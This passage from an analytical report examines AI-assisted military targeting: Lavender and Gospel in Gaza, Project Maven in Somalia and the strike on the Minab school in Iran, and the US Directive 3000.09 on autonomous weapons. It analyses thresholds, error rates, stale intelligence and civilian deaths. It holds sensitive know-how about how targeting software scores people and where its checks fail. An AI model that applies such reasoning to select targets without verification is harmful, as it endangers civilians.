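The predictive value has to exceed 90% if *H* is nine times *B*, as a commander might judge for a parked truck near houses. For a missile falling towards a crowded base, *B* might be nine times *H*, and 10% would be enough. The law sets limits that this calculation leaves out. The calculation also needs a predictive value, and none has been measured outside the envelope. That favours stopping attacks by default, with exceptions that commanders have considered and tested beforehand for defence against immediate threats.

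Limiting what a system does is easier to defend when it removes the part of the task that has become unreliable. A decision-support system can stop suggesting labels and just show analysts the images. A drone can keep navigating and recording video but stop selecting targets. But a weapon that keeps selecting targets at a different confidence setting is still doing the task it has not been shown to do reliably.

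Both approaches also require the system to detect that it is outside the envelope. In SAIL-ON's Monopoly test, a fallback that relied on the best agent's own detection would not have started in most trials with hard new classes. An order that limits the system to named regions and target classes does not depend on such detection, because staff can check those limits before a mission.

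## Lavender and the widening of who counts as a target in Gaza

An order limiting a system to certain target classes protects people only while the definitions of those classes stay the same. According to Israeli intelligence officers, Israel widened one class, "human targets", from a few dozen senior operatives to tens of thousands of people soon after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Software called Lavender helped find them.

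Most public information about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. He does not name them, which makes their claims hard to check, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of what they said.

### How the system scored people

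Abraham's sources said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system learned the characteristics of known members and then searched for the same characteristics in other residents. Yossi Sariel, who led the Israeli signals intelligence unit 8200, gave the examples of sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phone or address in a 2021 book. The book does not name Lavender, so it is unclear whether the system used these characteristics.

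Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred the learning method from a 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI. He described a tool that Human Rights Watch believes to be Lavender or a system built on the same technology. The method, positive-unlabelled learning, starts from a list of known members. Everyone else is unlabelled, which mixes undiscovered members with people who have no link to the group. If *x* is the data on a person, the usual form of the method assumes:

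p(on the list | *x*) = *c* × p(member | *x*)

Here *c* is the share of all members who are already on the list. Developers can estimate the left-hand side from their data, but they can't calculate *c* without knowing how many members remain undiscovered. The scores can therefore rank people, but a score of 80 need not mean an 80% chance of membership.

The equation also requires the known members to be a random sample of all members. This is doubtful in Gaza, because a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. If most people on the list were senior, a young fighter who rarely contacted any of them could score lower than a commander's brother.

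Some labels may also have been wrong. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely, including to civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A model trained to treat a rescue worker's calls as an example of militant behaviour will give higher scores to other civilians who make similar calls. Human Rights Watch points to a related risk in Israel's broad legal definitions, which the military has used to ban Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups.

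### From senior commanders to every member

In earlier wars, according to Abraham's sources, a "human target" was a senior operative whom the IDF could kill at home even with civilians nearby. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence of the man's rank, find his address and work out when he was at home. After 7 October, the IDF treated every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. The old procedure was too slow for so many people, so staff turned to automation.

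The IDF told the Guardian that its legal policy had not changed during the war, and that the law treats any member of an organised armed group as a lawful target. Both accounts could be true on this point, because a force can start bombing the homes of people it already considered lawful targets but had previously left alone.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For alleged junior members, the sources said, the only remaining check before bombing a home was whether the target was a man, because the armed wings had no women, and B. spent about 20 seconds on each target.

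Four of the sources said Lavender flagged about 37,000 people, a number B. described as the peak. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all of them in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. The check could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother. According to B., phones passed to other men accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes.

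### The military's account

The IDF told the Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that the database was a list of people eligible for attack. A longer statement by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, sets out the required procedure. A trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides on each strike after weighing its military advantage against the expected civilian harm. The procedure does not allow an attack based solely on a person's presence in the database.

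This statement describes what the rules require, whereas Abraham's sources described what officers did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts. Its view, as summarised in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), is that the IDF may have intended Lavender to store intelligence on persons of interest, while officers used it in practice to validate targets.

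That explanation does not account for the IDF's denial that it uses any system to predict who is a terrorist. In a 2023 lecture, a Unit 8200 commander introduced as "Col. Yoav" described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The denial could still be accurate if that system was separate from Lavender and the IDF no longer used it. Records of how long analysts spent on each person would help settle the dispute over human review, but the IDF does not appear to have published any.

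### How thresholds and definitions change the list

Both the 2023 lecture and Abraham's sources describe officers, not the software, setting the score above which a person became a target. B. said that superiors kept demanding more targets, and that on days with too few, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

The table below uses invented figures to show the effect of lowering the threshold. The software, the data and each person's score are the same in every row.

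| Lowest score accepted | People flagged | Members among them | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 75% |
| 70 | 37,000 | 20,100 | 16,900 | 54% |

A check of several hundred people from the first row would correctly find that 90% are members, but only about 41% of the 27,000 people added afterwards are. The real decline in accuracy is unknown and may have been much smaller. Still, if people with lower scores are less likely to be members, as the scores are meant to indicate, accuracy falls whenever officers lower the threshold.

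A looser definition can change the list too. According to B., when the army defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, the system began listing police officers and civil defence personnel. This is concept shift, because the same data about a person now get a different label. Training the program on new labels is enough to cause it, even if developers rewrite none of the code.

The definition also affects the measured accuracy. In a hypothetical group of 100 flagged people, 70 are fighters, 20 work for the police or civil defence and 10 have no link to Hamas. Accuracy is 90% if checkers count any affiliation with Hamas as correct, but 70% if they count only fighters. Abraham's article does not make clear which definition the sample check used. It describes the check as one of affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere treats the 10% counted as errors as people outside the military wing.

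The war probably changed the meaning of the data. If 20% of members and 2% of other residents often changed address before the war, knowing that a person did so would have multiplied the odds that he was a member by ten. On 13 October, Israel ordered more than one million people to leave northern Gaza. If 80% of both groups had moved by the end of the month, a change of address would not help distinguish members from other residents, but a model trained on earlier data would still treat it as suspicious. One of Abraham's sources said that people in Gaza also changed phones "all the time" during the war. The sample check took place about a week after the evacuation order, so it may have captured some of this effect, but not the effect of later moves.

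### What a 10% error means in people

If 10% of 37,000 people were wrongly flagged, that is 3,700 people. The 10% is an estimate from a sample, so the true number could be higher or lower. If the sample had 30 errors among 300 people, for example, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people, assuming the sample represented the whole list. If officers later lowered the threshold and the error rate rose to 20%, the number would be 7,400.

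Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so 3,700 false alarms would mean the system wrongly flagged only about one in 600 of the people who were not members. The number is large because the system scored nearly the whole population. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) argues that even a low error rate would endanger thousands of civilians when software proposes targets at such speed. It also warns that a stated success rate can mislead because it shifts as new data come in.

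The figure of 3,700 is not a count of deaths, since the IDF did not attack everyone on the list. It also leaves out several things that a commander would need to know:

- How many members the system missed. A check of flagged people can't show this.
- Whether the person was at home. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, tracked people and alerted officers when they entered their family homes. Abraham's sources said that bombs sometimes hit a house when the target was elsewhere. Human Rights Watch considers phone location data too inaccurate to establish where a particular person is.
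- Who else was in the house. If a strike killed a correctly identified fighter and ten relatives, the sample check would still count Lavender's result as correct.

### Gospel and the choice of buildings

Lavender scored people, while a system called Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposed buildings and other structures. The IDF says it first used Gospel in a 2021 operation and that the system suggests objects for an analyst to investigate. Human Rights Watch thinks Gospel probably uses positive-unlabelled learning too, though less is known about it.

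The IDF said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or nearly 430 a day. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) put the total at more than 22,000 by mid-December and reported the military's claim that Gospel reduced civilian casualties. Neither total shows how many of the targets came from Gospel. An intelligence source quoted by Nadibaidze and colleagues said that staff had no time to examine targets in depth and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

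Gospel's target classes reportedly included tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Current and former intelligence analysts have described power targets as civilian structures that the IDF attacked to shock residents into putting pressure on Hamas. Better image recognition would not have protected these buildings, because they were attacked for the effect on civilians rather than for a military use that software could misidentify. The choice of family homes depended on who lived there, so wrongly identifying someone as a militant could make their home a target.

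### Later accounts and the question of Lebanon

Newer accounts have mostly supported the original description of how Lavender works. In the September 2026 interview *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”*, legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and computer scientist Rainer Rehak describe the same 1-to-100 score, adjustable threshold and positive-unlabelled learning. They add that Lavender's results pass through other systems, which coordinate and time the attacks. Rehak attributes the amount of data available, including phone locations, payments and family relationships, to Israel's control over Gaza.

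The introduction to that interview also says the software searches for targets in Lebanon but gives no source. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside Israel’s AI targeting system* (2026) provides better evidence of some form of AI-driven targeting there. It reports that Israel has used a system that combines data from phones, cameras, Wi-Fi signals, drones and social media against the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah.

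Israel targeted Ahmad Turmus, 62, a liaison between Hezbollah and the residents of his village. His family said he was a former fighter who had moved to an administrative role. Israel said he worked on "military and financial matters" to rebuild Hezbollah's infrastructure. His case raises the same question about definitions as those of the police officers in Gaza, but it does not show that the system Israel used was Lavender.

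The IDF describes Lavender as a database on armed groups in the Gaza Strip. It is unclear whether Israel used it in Iran. Using it in Lebanon or Iran would have required new lists of known members, since Hezbollah fighters and Iranian officers may not communicate or move as Hamas members do. Israel might also have had less complete data on civilians in those countries, which would have made it harder to tell members from civilians.

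### Whether policy or software did more harm

Much of the later argument is about what caused the civilian deaths. Abraham himself told Democracy Now! that the systems, combined with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy, wiped out whole families. His sources said that during the first weeks officers were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior member, preferred to attack these targets at home, and used unguided bombs on them. The IDF denies that it sets the permitted level of civilian harm by category of target. It says most of its munitions are precision-guided, and that aircraft systems calculate the release point for unguided bombs.

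A simple calculation separates the effects. Let *N* be the number of strikes, *e* the share aimed at a misidentified person and *k* the average number of other people killed in each strike. If every strike kills the person it was aimed at, and the other people killed are civilians, then:

civilian deaths = *N* × (*e* + *k*)

The table applies this to 100 strikes.

| Misidentified (*e*) | Others killed per strike (*k*) | Members killed | Civilians killed | Civilian share of deaths |
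|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 90 | 510 | 85% |
| 0% | 5 | 100 | 500 | 83% |
| 10% | 1 | 90 | 110 | 55% |

The values of *k*, the number of other people killed per strike, are assumptions. B. said that the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week and later rose again, but the limit doesn't show the average number killed. Abraham cites UN figures of 6,120 deaths in 1,340 families during the first month, about 4.6 per family, though not all of them died in strikes on people whom Lavender had flagged. With five others killed per strike, perfect identification would have prevented only ten of the 510 civilian deaths. Orders about where to attack, which bombs to use and how many civilian deaths to accept would have mattered far more.

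The timing also points to policy. B. said that officers attacked "almost without considering collateral damage" in the first week, about a week before the army gave blanket approval for Lavender's lists.

But the software could still have done great harm by increasing *N*. If each strike killed five civilians, 50 strikes on senior commanders would kill 250, while 1,000 strikes on junior members would kill 5,000. B. recalled that his unit went through its targets very quickly, which suggests that without automation a shortage of targets would have limited the attacks on homes. Ben Daniel (2026) combines both explanations in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, arguing that the leaders' intent came first, and that AI sped up the mass bombardment and made it look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

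Neustein (2026) argues in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* that the use of Lavender was unavoidable. According to Lebanon24's Arabic summary, she cites the more than 240 hostages, foreign pressure to shorten the war and the volume of intelligence. She thinks that relying only on human checks might have pushed Israel towards less precise methods. The time pressure was real, but part of the workload came from Israel's decision to pursue every junior member. Faster target selection also does little for precision if the military then drops an unguided bomb on a family home.

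Neustein adds that human analysts also make mistakes and have biases. B. likewise trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The sample check cannot show whether they are right, because the army took the analysts' judgement as correct and measured how often Lavender's output matched it. To find out whether Lavender or the analysts were more accurate, the army would have needed independent evidence of who the people in the sample were.

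## Project Maven, from Somalia to the school strike in Minab

Israel has published little about how its officers used Lavender. More is publicly known about Project Maven, an American programme. It began in 2017 with image recognition for drone video, and by 2026 it was helping staff rank targets in Iran. Its effect on civilians is disputed in both Somalia and Iran. In Somalia, civilian deaths from US strikes rose after Maven arrived. In Iran, a missile attack on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people on the first day of the war.

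### From drone video to ranked targets

Project Maven has two main products. Its recognition algorithms find people, vehicles and other objects in images and video. The Maven Smart System puts these detections on a map with data from radar, satellites, text reports and other sources, and helps staff choose targets and match weapons to them.

Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson outlines the programme's history in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. The Pentagon was worried about China's military technology and turned to Google and several start-ups. Google decided not to renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing the work. Palantir then built the Maven Smart System, while Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others supplied algorithms.

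One early aim was to tell men, women and children apart. In one case, Microsoft found such subclasses too hard to distinguish because an object could be as small as three pixels, so it kept only two classes, people and vehicles. Manson stresses that the algorithms have since improved. But even a correct detection of a "vehicle" does not show who is inside.

By March 2026, the US military had more than 25,000 Maven accounts, with users in every combatant command. That month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that made Maven a program of record, a status that brings steady funding from Congress. In the memo, he also pushed all branches of the armed forces to adopt Maven by September, according to Military Times.

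The system now includes Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. A later section covers Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Accounts of Claude's role differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Claude as a tool that scans and summarises documents, while Maven itself can suggest targets and help rank them. Military Times reports that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

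That last figure is about the same as the number of targets US forces struck that day, and CSIS says those targets came from a list CENTCOM had kept for years. If both accounts are right, the software mostly selected and ranked existing records. A high rank then shows only that a target would be important if its record were correct.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, over 3,000 in the first days, 11,000 by 31 March and more than 13,000 by the April ceasefire. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still using the 13,000 figure on 10 November, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Claims Trump 'Kicked Their Teeth In' With 'Historic Military Victory'* (2026). Manson notes that AI does not account for all of these strikes, and there appears to be no public figure for how many it helped to select.

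### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's algorithms reached Baledogle Airbase in Somalia, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. By then US forces had been fighting insurgents in Somalia, mainly al-Shabaab, for over a decade. On 18 November 2026 The Intercept and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, published an analysis of alleged US strikes in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) presents the results, and *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the figures. The last row of the table is calculated from these figures.

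| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came with the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The remaining 19 deaths in the increase reflect a higher average per strike.

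The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous to civilians is weak. The share rose from one in seven of the earlier strikes (about nine) to one in five of the later ones (about 31). If the underlying share had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a difference this large about a quarter of the time.

The count may also include allegations with weaker evidence than Airwars used in the past. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) gave Airwars' estimate of civilian deaths since 2007 as 71 to 139, while the US military's Africa Command (AFRICOM) admitted two. The new minimum is 104 for only four of those years. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* later listed 91 to 167 deaths in cases where US forces had confirmed the harm or Airwars had graded the reporting as fair, and 244 to 407 alleged deaths in all. A wider definition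 doesn't invalidate the comparison if Airwars applied it equally to both periods. However, if local reporting improved over those years, it could account for some of the apparent rise in deaths.

### Looser strike rules as an explanation

The Trump administration changed the rules for strikes in Somalia months before Maven arrived. In early 2017 it declared part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. According to The Nation, AFRICOM could now attack anyone it deemed a member of al-Shabaab, whereas previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Fewer government agencies had to vet an attack. Shabibi adds that officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and that the military used more private contractors.

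Amnesty International found that strikes surged in April 2017, according to Space Daily. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, in a count archived in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, found that strikes in Somalia and Yemen together more than tripled during Trump's first year. Amnesty also blamed the broader mandate for incidents such as the deaths of three civilian men on 12 November 2017, weeks before Maven arrived, as The Intercept (2019) reported.

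Shabibi's "before Maven" period therefore contains about 16 months under the old rules and eight under the new ones. Suppose the new rules tripled the monthly number of strikes from *r* to 3*r*, and nothing else affected it. The first period would have 16*r* + 8 × 3*r* = 40*r* strikes, and the second would have 24 × 3*r* = 72*r*, or 1.8 times as many. The actual ratio was 2.4. A tripling would explain much of the increase but not all of it, and the rest could be due to Maven, the contractors or an expanding campaign.

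A better test would compare April to November 2017 with the months that followed, when the looser rules applied throughout. Even that could not isolate Maven's effect, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across a large enough sample.

The article includes no response from the Pentagon. In 2019, AFRICOM told reporters that its 110 airstrikes since June 2017 had killed more than 800 terrorists and no civilians, and that al-Shabaab had an interest in claiming otherwise. US forces have since confirmed five civilian deaths in Somalia. Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

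*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Airwars' own version of the article, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The figures support this, but they would not show a reduction if the looser rules were increasing deaths at the same time.

Developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage, so unfamiliar terrain is a poor explanation for its early errors in Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Mistakes there carried less risk for the programme. They also attracted fewer investigators, so the developers had fewer chances to learn from them.

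There is an account of what the software did in one strike elsewhere, during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and severely injured a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, the software correctly identified a vehicle and people wrongly judged it to be hostile, an error that a more accurate vehicle detector would not have prevented.

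### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The building had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, shows that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

The most detailed account of what went wrong is a September investigation by Bloomberg, which the Los Angeles Times republished as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It draws on officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Commercial images suggest that builders had finished the walls and separate entrances by 2017, and one from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website and used social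 media.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the main military intelligence database, so the note never reached the people who developed targets. That database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. The Decoder reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to the official target database.

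Analysts reviewed the building several times, but no one updated its entry. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, adds that the imagery in use was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the walls and play markings had appeared, so even these old images might have shown that the site had changed if someone had compared them with earlier ones.

The entry, which still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, went into the Maven Smart System with other possible targets. The Guard's naval forces were high on CENTCOM's list, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had needed hours to prepare such a list in earlier conflicts, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes.

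Some CENTCOM personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence but could not explain why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for detecting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Automation bias at CENTCOM seems to have meant trusting the software to do a check that nobody had assigned to it, whereas in Patriot crews it meant trusting a classification the computer had made.

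At least three human checks could have caught the error:

- **Target vetting.** The Decoder describes this check on the underlying intelligence as optional under US doctrine. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip it for the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM did review its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process for this one.
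- **A final look before the strike.** According to Albergotti, reviewers normally look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours. If they notice an anomaly, they can request a computer comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone did.
- **A civilian-harm review.** This was not mandatory but had become routine, and nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the site. Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90%, and CENTCOM's had shrunk from ten people to one. Planners had also decided not to involve the team.

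CNN reported on 7 July that senior officers had also received messages warning that the intelligence on targets in Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after 'bypassed warnings'*. If the report is accurate, someone had recognised the general problem before the attack, even if nobody had noticed this particular school.

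The missiles hit at about 10:45 a.m. on 28 February, around an hour after the bombing of Iran began, according to an Iranian governor quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Bloomberg's sources said two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds.

### Differing death tolls

Published death tolls range from more than 150 to at least 175. The main figures appear in ProPublica, Military Times, The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026), The Daily Beast's *U.S. Suspected of War Crimes After School Missile Strike* and the Los Angeles Times.

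| Reported | Deaths | Children among them | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | more than 165 | most under 12 | Iranian health officials |
| March | at least 168 | more than 100 under 12 | UN and Iranian officials |
| March | at least 175 | most of the dead | Iran's ambassador to the UN |
| September | more than 150 | about 120 schoolchildren | Iranian officials |
| September | more than 150 | at least 123 | Bloomberg |

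These figures conflict less than they seem to. Almost all of them are minimums, so "more than 150" is also true if 175 people died, and some counts of children cover only those under 12. But the totals come largely from Iranian officials, and the United States has published no count. Early totals may have included missing people or counted some victims twice, which would explain why later reports gave a lower minimum, but there is no public list to settle this. The best-supported statement is that the attack killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The total may have been about 175.

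### The unreleased investigation

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and a preliminary review reached the same conclusion by early March. The full investigation began that month. Officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon said it was still under way.

President Trump, who had earlier suggested that Iran was to blame, told Fox News on 14 July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. A source close to the White House told NewsNation that the cause was "bad intel; old maps". In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had recklessly failed to verify the target. The section on international law covers the duty to verify.

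In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft has similar language.

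In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that they planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The elections passed without its release. On 22 November the Russian news site 72news, relaying an article in The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike. The available account of the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials and outside investigators, and the full report could change it.

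### Stale data, human error and speed

Albergotti's sources blamed people in March, before the September account appeared. They argued that analysts had failed to recognise changes in the images and missed public information, and that AI would probably not have made this error. An internet search might have identified the school, which appeared even in Iranian business listings. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, had no inside knowledge but also thought the missile had gone to the coordinates it was given, which would make this a failure of targeting rather than of AI.

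The evidence supports the first part of this argument. The false classification was in the database before Maven ranked the site, and if an analyst had corrected it, CENTCOM would have had no reason to recommend a strike there. No public evidence shows that an algorithm mistook the school for a military building. It is also unclear whether Claude processed this entry.

The second part, that AI might have caught the error, depends on what the AI had to do. Maven was already in use and did not catch it. Ranking software uses the classification in a record without checking it, and a language model asked to justify an attack on a "Revolutionary Guard facility" would do the same. A different tool could have compared the record with recent images, maps and websites. Palantir added something like this after the strike, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already found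 some anomalies. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published the tool's error rates.

Such a tool could be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 listed targets have changed use, and that the tool flags nine of them along with 10% of the other 990. Analysts would then have 108 cases to examine, of which only one in 12 would be a real problem. A predictive value this low is disastrous in software that proposes attacks, but here each false alarm only takes up some of an analyst's time. At half an hour each, the 108 cases would take 54 hours.

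The 892 targets without a flag still include one outdated record. If staff treat the missing flag as proof that a target is valid, they may drop other checks that would have caught the outdated record. Many small clinics and schools also have no website for the tool to find, and an enemy could create false listings to protect a military site.

The opposing claim is that speed left too little time to check targets. Officials in the inquiry said the administration's demand for an overwhelming first day shortened the time for finalising targets. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, presented such speed as an achievement. He said one person had done the work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks, while 50 to 100 people had taken six months to do half as many in the 2003 Iraq war. Working 12 hours a day without a break, that person would have had about five minutes per target. Sankar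 has a product to sell and did not say which tasks he was counting, so the figure may leave out checks that other staff did.

More time might not have saved the school. Analysts had years before the war to correct the entry, and they reviewed the building several times without doing so. But if CNN's account of the warnings is right, staff had a better chance of correcting it in the final weeks, because by then they knew that the intelligence as a whole needed checking.

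A full recheck might have been possible. If each target took half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. Twenty analysts working eight-hour days could finish in a little over three days. CENTCOM's former civilian-harm team of ten would need a little over six, and its one remaining member about 63. The software made it possible to prepare many targets quickly, but commanders and political leaders decided how many to attack on the first day and how many people would check them.

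The two explanations are therefore compatible. People created and kept the false record, and the pace of planning, together with misplaced trust in Maven, made it less likely that anyone would find it. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was Project Maven's first director, has warned that relying on machines risks "short-circuiting critical human review". He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined so much as a career over two decades of counterterrorism that he could barely find people for the work in 2017.

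### A known target whose meaning has changed

Minab is an example of concept shift because the correct label for the same coordinates changed from "military facility" to "school". The physical change began when a wall divided one compound into two places with different uses. A record that listed the compound as a single object could not show the division until somebody split the entry.

Concept shift sometimes leaves no visible trace, as when a clinic opens in an unaltered headquarters, but at Minab the pitch, the markings and the new entrances were visible from above. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs could still have missed the change if it checked only the target record, because an entry for a Revolutionary Guard naval site is typical of a list of Iranian targets.

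The case also suggests that knowing more about a region does not always make targeting safer. CENTCOM had planned for a war with Iran for decades, the building did not move, and Albergotti's sources would have expected it to be a deliberate target, chosen in advance. In a country with no records, analysts have to investigate a site before they can list it, but at Minab the existing record made that work seem finished.

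The age of a classification is therefore evidence of how reliable it is. Suppose that one site in 200 changes its use each year. Of 1,000 records, about five would be wrong a year after analysts checked them, and about 34 would be wrong after seven years. The real rate is unknown, and not every change turns a military site into a civilian one. But if a system showed the date of the last independent check next to each target's rank, a commander could see which recommendations rested on old information. The date would be useful only if the analyst had looked at new evidence, because reapproving the old entry would just make the record look more recent.

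## What US rules require when the place, target or enemy changes

The Pentagon's rules on autonomy would probably not have prevented the error at Minab, because they apply to weapons and hardly at all to software that recommends targets. The main rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires tests against an enemy who adapts, and a new approval when an autonomous weapon's missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those already approved. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version by early September, but by early December there was no public sign of one.

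### Which systems the directive covers

The directive classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An operator who sends a munition after a particular formation of enemy tanks is using a semi-autonomous weapon, because the formation is a specific target group. If the munition may attack any tank of a certain model in an area, it is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific target group.

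Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. Sending one to a new country is therefore itself a matter for human judgment. The directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop", and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the previous version. Even so, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop".

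According to The Cove, an Australian Army website that compares allied policies, Britain's equivalent phrase in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936) is "appropriate human oversight". "Oversight" suggests supervising a system at work, while "judgment" more clearly includes the earlier decision to use it. Whether a force may use a system outside the conditions in which testers have assured it depends on detailed rules about testing and approval, not on either phrase.

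The US directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided or manually guided munitions, mines, unexploded ordnance, or systems that are not weapon systems. The last exclusion covers most decision-support software. The boundary is blurry, because pointing out possible targets to an operator counts as a semi-autonomous function when a weapon system does it. But Maven is a separate program that serves many headquarters, so the directive's retesting clauses probably did not apply when Maven moved from Somalia to Ukraine and Iran.

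A more general rule does cover such software. One of the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive reproduces, calls for AI systems to have well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout their lives, but it doesn't specify who must approve a new use.

### The clauses on change

Seven parts of the directive bear on a change of place, target or enemy.

| Clause | Subject | Requirement |
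|---|---|---|
| 1.2.a(1)(a) | An enemy who adapts | Tests must give enough confidence that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against practicable countermeasures |
| 1.2.a(1)(b) | Time, area and other limits | A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the limits must end it or get further input from the operator |
| 2.12.a | Use in war | Commanders must use the weapon consistently with its design, testing, training and approval |
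| 3.b | New data | Tests must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the AI on new data |
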